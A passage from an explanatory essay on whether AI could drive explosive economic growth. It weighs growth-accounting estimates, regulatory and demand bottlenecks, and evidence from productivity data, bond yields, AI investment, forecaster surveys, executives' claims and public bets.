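Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6% of GDP, and the other two multiply to a 14.4% saving in total costs. Multiplying these gives 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher figure for each of the four inputs, so no single input explains the tenfold gap between their estimate and Acemoglu's.

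Acemoglu's evidence is now old. The 20% builds on a 2023 classification of the tasks that models like GPT-4 could speed up, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. The 27% averages two experiments, on customer service and professional writing, with AI tools that predate GPT-4. Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has since beaten every human result on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam.

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 for three scenarios running to 2030, the most extreme of which adds 2.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Earlier estimates from the bank Goldman Sachs, the consultancy McKinsey, economists at the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, are lower:

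| Estimate | What it measures | Points added to annual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu (2024) | TFP over ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | US GDP to 2035 | about 0.15 |
| McKinsey (2023) | Labour productivity to 2040 | 0.1–0.6 |
| OECD (2024) | TFP over ten years | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | TFP over ten years | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | US labour productivity over ten years | about 1.5 |
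| Korinek and colleagues (2026), extreme scenario | TFP to 2030 | 2.1 |

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it also rises when workers get more equipment. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) reports that it grew by about 1.5% a year in the US during the 2010s, roughly half its pace in the 1995–2004 boom. Goldman Sachs was therefore predicting something like a return to that boom.

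These figures cover short periods and mostly assume partial automation, so they don't settle what could happen by 2100. Acemoglu's formula could not produce a decade of explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI could do every task and cut labour costs to zero, the gain would equal labour's share of output. If that share is 57%, as Aghion and Bunel assume, the gain is 4.6% a year over ten years. The formula is a good approximation for small changes, but it leaves out the extra AI workers that firms could build with the proceeds and the possibility that AI would speed up research.

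### Slow institutions and regulation

The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that as intelligence becomes cheap, other constraints matter more, and that large parts of the economy, such as government, health care and education, are slow to change. Half a point a year would still make output about 45% higher by 2100 than it would otherwise be.

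*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar case. It separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and argues that adoption takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after their early races in the desert. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they are paid more.

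AI could, however, speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI could plan a factory's new layout, write the software and train the staff. A firm could also use a system that did a whole job much as it uses a remote employee, with little reorganisation. These abilities would shorten delays caused by a lack of expertise, but they would do less to shorten construction times and nothing to win over people who don't want the change.

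Those people may be powerful. Benjamin Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist being replaced, as airline owners and pilots would resist a technology that made aircraft worthless. Davidson suggests AI could do most of the work while a qualified person gives legal approval, but that approval may then become a bottleneck.

Davidson's stronger answer is that regulation would have to hold almost everywhere to prevent explosive growth. If one region let AI and robots automate its economy, others would either copy it or fall behind. If a region with 1% of world output grew by 35% a year while everywhere else grew by 3%, world growth would reach 30% after about 23 years. Strict rules in most countries might therefore delay explosive growth by a generation without preventing it. But the region would need to import chips and raw materials, so other countries could stop it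 if they acted together.

### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, bring many of these objections together. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7% would double output in 15 years, while 30% would multiply it about 50-fold. They argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

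1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Competition is the best reason to expect the first. A firm that automates early can undercut its rivals, and a government that holds back risks falling behind economically and militarily. Moll and Imas's time limit matters most here, because an economy that takes 40 years to automate would fail their test but could still pass the 130% test before 2100.

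The third assumption is hard to satisfy if most income goes to a few owners of AI who can't spend it all. But new factories, robots and chips count towards GDP, so owners who reinvest their income also add to growth. Governments could also tax some of this income and give it to people who would spend it. Investment could not run far ahead of consumption forever, but it might for long enough to produce one year of 30% growth.

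Cyberattacks could do damage quickly, because breaking one weak component can halt a whole system. But losses would have to grow as fast as the economy to prevent explosive growth permanently, and defenders would have AI too. A single disaster would more likely delay explosive growth than prevent it.

The fifth assumption may fail even if AI does most research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between radical and incremental innovation. In this model, automating research beyond a certain point leads firms to choose safer, smaller advances, because rivals will soon overtake whatever they invent. Knowledge can still grow faster overall, since innovations come more often. Explosive growth also doesn't strictly require explosive technological progress if AI workers are cheap enough, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's second model.

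The problem with the second assumption is the least likely to go away with time. People may still want other people to look after their children or serve their coffee, even when a machine could. Korinek told Understanding AI that anything only humans can provide, such as human connection, would become relatively more expensive. If such services made up 20% of spending and did not grow, everything else would have to grow by 39% in a year to bring total growth to 30%. If they made up half of spending, everything else would have to grow by 69%, and at 80% it would have to nearly quadruple.

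Today's spending on human labour is a poor guide to how large that share would be, because no machine can yet do most jobs. Live performance is a better guide, because cheap recordings have been available for a century. People spend very little of their income on it, despite being far richer than their ancestors, and new products have kept competing for their money. Child care and nursing could turn out differently, because the person giving the care is a large part of what families pay for.

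## What economic data, markets and forecasters indicate

Unless the change is very sudden, faster growth should show up in economic statistics well before a 30% year. Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, computers and software keep getting cheaper. If they can easily replace other inputs (an elasticity of substitution above 1), firms use more and more of them, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, and growth keeps rising.

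Nordhaus drew seven tests from this model, including that productivity and wage growth should accelerate, capital should take a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Five of the seven tests failed on US data to 2014. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that the trends pointed to a singularity in about 2100.

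The productivity test would probably still fail. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% over the year, which is ordinary growth. The investment figures have changed much more. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter count the capital spending of five large technology firms as AI investment. This spending equaled 3.3% of US private fixed investment in 2022, and they expect it to reach 13.7% in 2026.

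The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. This increase is in the level of GDP and comes from construction, so it would appear even if the finished data centres were useless.

Ordinary productivity figures are evidence against explosive growth in the next two or three years, but they are very weak evidence about 2060. Both sides of the debate expect roughly normal growth as long as people still do most of the essential work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios up to 2030, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. Nordhaus's tests rely on gradual trends, so they would also give little warning if AI went quickly from helping workers to replacing them.

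### What interest rates can reveal

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could give earlier warning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. The textbook version of this relationship is:

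r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, and g is expected growth in consumption per person. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and m is the annual chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were instead certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

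Using inflation-linked government bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to be followed by faster GDP growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than they appear to. They found similar results for 89 countries when they estimated real rates from professional inflation forecasts. In an earlier post, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

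Real rates have risen during 2026. Ten-year US inflation-linked bonds paid 2.95% above inflation in early December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September came from higher real rates, as the AI argument predicts. But there are more ordinary explanations. *U.S., Eurozone Bond Yields Rise Ahead of Inflation, Rates Outlook* (Morningstar, 2026) linked a November rise in yields to expected rate increases by the US and European central banks.

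A simple calculation gives a sense of how much AI should matter. Suppose a bond becomes worthless to its owner if explosive growth or extinction comes before it matures. A 10% chance of that lowers the bond's price by 10%, and spreading the loss over the bond's life gives the rise in its annual yield:

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield (points) | Rise in 30-year yield (points) |
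| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

These figures are upper limits, because a bond would keep some of its value if fast growth began shortly before it matured. Even so, a 50% chance of 30% growth in the last five years of a ten-year bond would add more than four percentage points to its yield (with γ at 1). The total yield is only 2.95%, which suggests, on this argument, that investors don't think explosive growth is likely within ten years.

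Over longer periods, the possibility of explosive growth affects bond yields too little for them to be of much use as evidence. A 10% chance of explosive growth by 2056 would add at most 0.4 percentage points to a 30-year yield. By comparison, EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose 0.29 points in ten days in November. The US government sells no bonds longer than 30 years, so its yields provide no direct evidence about the years from 2056 to 2100.

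It is also unclear whether good news about AI raises interest rates at all. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

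The textbook formula implies that investors reacted to faster AI progress by expecting slower growth (by about 0.05 percentage points a year) or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. This seems odd, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI's gains may go mostly to wealthy people who save much of their income, and so buy more bonds. Or they may go to shareholders, leaving the households that hold safe bonds worse off. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung and co-authors raise the further possibility that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

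Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca reach opposite results about AI's effect on interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and rates rise substantially beforehand. In a newer paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If the newer model is right, today's rates are only weak evidence against fast growth, even in the next decade.

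### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter start from investment instead. They assume that firms invest the amount that maximises their profits, and work out how productive AI would have to become to justify the spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five firms' combined capital spending was $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027.

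In the model, the best amount of AI capital rises in proportion to AI's productivity. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the firms had $620 billion of AI capital before the boom, and that they will invest about $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027. After allowing for 25% depreciation a year, this spending makes sense only if AI's productivity rises about 2.7-fold. They then suppose that 2028 and 2029 each bring a 50% chance of another boom of the same size:

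| Further booms | Probability in the model | Total gain in US GDP from AI | Average gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3% |

Wachter and Wachter call the scenario with two further booms "Singularity", but its average growth is far below 30%. They calculate that this scenario would raise the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, so large gains from AI could be consistent with today's bond yields.

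The probabilities are assumptions, and the investment data don't show that another boom has a 50% chance. The 2.7-fold figure measures what managers appear to believe, and many managers can make the same mistake, as telecom firms did when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter write that if the boom doesn't come, the investment will be "the largest capital misallocation in history". The spending is good evidence that well-informed firms expect AI to matter much more than Acemoglu does, but it isn't evidence that they expect explosive growth.

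### Metaculus and a 2022 tournament

Forecasters on Metaculus have answered several questions that bear directly on 30% world growth. A later one is Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth*, which asks about the highest annual rate this century. The ranges in the table should cover the middle half of the combined forecast, as is usual on the site:

| Question | Forecast | Range | Forecasters | Date |
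| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak | 2055 | 2035–2123 | 114 | 30 October 2025 |
| Chance of 30% world growth in a year within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% | none | 174 | 30 October 2025 |
| Time from general AI to the first 25% rise in world output | 3.4 years | 1.6 years before to 13.7 years after | 65 | 30 October 2025 |
| Highest annual world growth this century | 11.3% | 7.2–28.9% | 52 | 19 August 2026 |

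The first and last forecasts contradict each other. If there is an even chance of a year of 30% growth by 2055, the median forecast for the century's highest growth rate should be at least 30%. It is 11.3%, with only a one-in-four chance of growth above 28.9%. The first forecast implies a chance of between 50% and 75% by 2100.

The two questions probably attracted different people, since someone who thinks 30% growth will never happen has little reason to answer a question about when it will. Both groups are also small, and forecasters who won't learn the answer for decades have little reason to keep their forecasts consistent or up to date. The ten months between the forecasts don't explain the conflict, because AI made a great deal of progress in that time, yet the later forecast is lower. Neither median is therefore a reliable estimate of the chance of such growth by 2100.

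The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In a survey at the end, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that world GDP would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in some year by 2070. A 30% rise by 2070 must be less likely still, but the question leaves out the last 30 years of the century. The AI experts tended to give higher odds of very large GDP growth.

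The same superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would fully and cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much. Dividing their 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 13% gives, very roughly, a 29% chance of such growth if that kind of AI arrived. Much of their doubt about growth therefore came from doubt that such AI would arrive.

Their AI forecasts have done badly. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, but AI reached it in July 2025. This is a good reason to raise the 13%, and the 3.75% along with it, but not much of a reason to change the 29%, which depends on what AI would do to the economy.

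### What economists expect for the US

Karger and colleagues asked how highly capable AI would affect growth. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey, so the sample may not be typical.

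Participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all five-day freelance programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

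The forecasts are for US growth, averaged over five years:

| Group | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' 5.3% is far below 30%, although the rapid scenario comes close to the conditions under which Erdil and Besiroglu's models produce growth above that level. The economists' most common reason for expecting less was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also cited trade wars, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when AI with these abilities would be nearly 20 years old.

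The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid progress, the 90th percentile for average annual growth was 8.43%. One year of 30% growth and four of 3% would average 7.9%, so an average of 8.43% could in principle include a year of 30% growth, though growth would have to jump and then fall straight back. Karger and colleagues capped the combined forecasts at 10%, so the forecasts don't show how much probability the economists gave to 15% or 30%.

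### Claims by AI company leaders

People who run AI companies expect much faster growth, but their claims cover different places and periods and mean different things. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, which they discuss in the context of advanced economies. In October 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the US economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) described this as a forecast from one of the company's internal models.

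The extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts US GDP in 2030 at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices. Korinek and colleagues, who built the model behind the scenario, write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and give them no probabilities. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. Others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, so it can't show whether growth would reach 30% after 2030.

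Elon Musk has made several claims. In a December 2025 post that ForkLog reproduced, Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. ForkLog took this to mean US growth. Musk later told a G20 summit that AI would add 20–30%, or $20–30 trillion, to the world economy, and perhaps ten times as much when combined with humanoid robots. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* calls this an addition to "growth", but the dollar figures only make sense as a rise in the level of output. The table assumes that it takes ten years, and that US output was about $31 trillion in 2026:

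| Claim | Where | Annual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Advanced economies | 10–15% |
| Anthropic's modest scenario | US, to 2030 | 2.4% on average |
| Anthropic's substantial scenario | US, to 2030 | 4% on average |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario (Clark's $44 trillion) | US, to 2030 | 9% on average, reaching 15% |
| Musk, within 12–18 months | US, by mid-2027 | at least 10% |
| Musk, "possible" in about five years | US, around 2030 | at least 100% |
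| Musk, AI without robots | World | 1.8–2.7 points extra |
| Musk, AI with robots | World | roughly 12–15 points extra |

Only Musk's claim of triple-digit growth comes close to meeting the 30% threshold, because a boom in the US alone would have to more than double US output in a year to raise world output that much. If the US grew at 15% and everywhere else at 3%, world output would grow by about 6%.

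AI executives know more than most economists about what their next models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or builders will use them. They also profit when investors expect fast growth. Moll and Imas suggest that people in the industry may be extrapolating from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed how everyone works.

### Bets on fast growth

In August 2026, some participants in this debate bet on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total that it will, against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of this rise is 20%.

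The bet shows only that one side puts the chance above about 20% and the other below it. MacAskill's side may need to be more confident than that, because it would collect its winnings after the country had become much richer, when an extra dollar would matter less. The bet also covers only one country over seven years, and a growth rate half as high, so Moll could easily win it and world growth could still exceed 30% in a year before 2100.

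Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth greatly, has two bets that annual world economic growth will reach 30% by January 2043. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he staked $1,000 against $4,000 from Ted Sanders and $500 against $2,000 from Bryan Caplan. He breaks even on average in each bet if his chance of winning is 20%. He also wins the bet with Sanders if world energy consumption rises 30% above its previous peak in a single year, which could happen without a similar rise in GWP.

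Caplan is betting against Barnett mainly because he expects regulation to hold growth back. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when a building permit can take a decade, although the bet requires only a 30% rise. They set the stakes in shares of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right.
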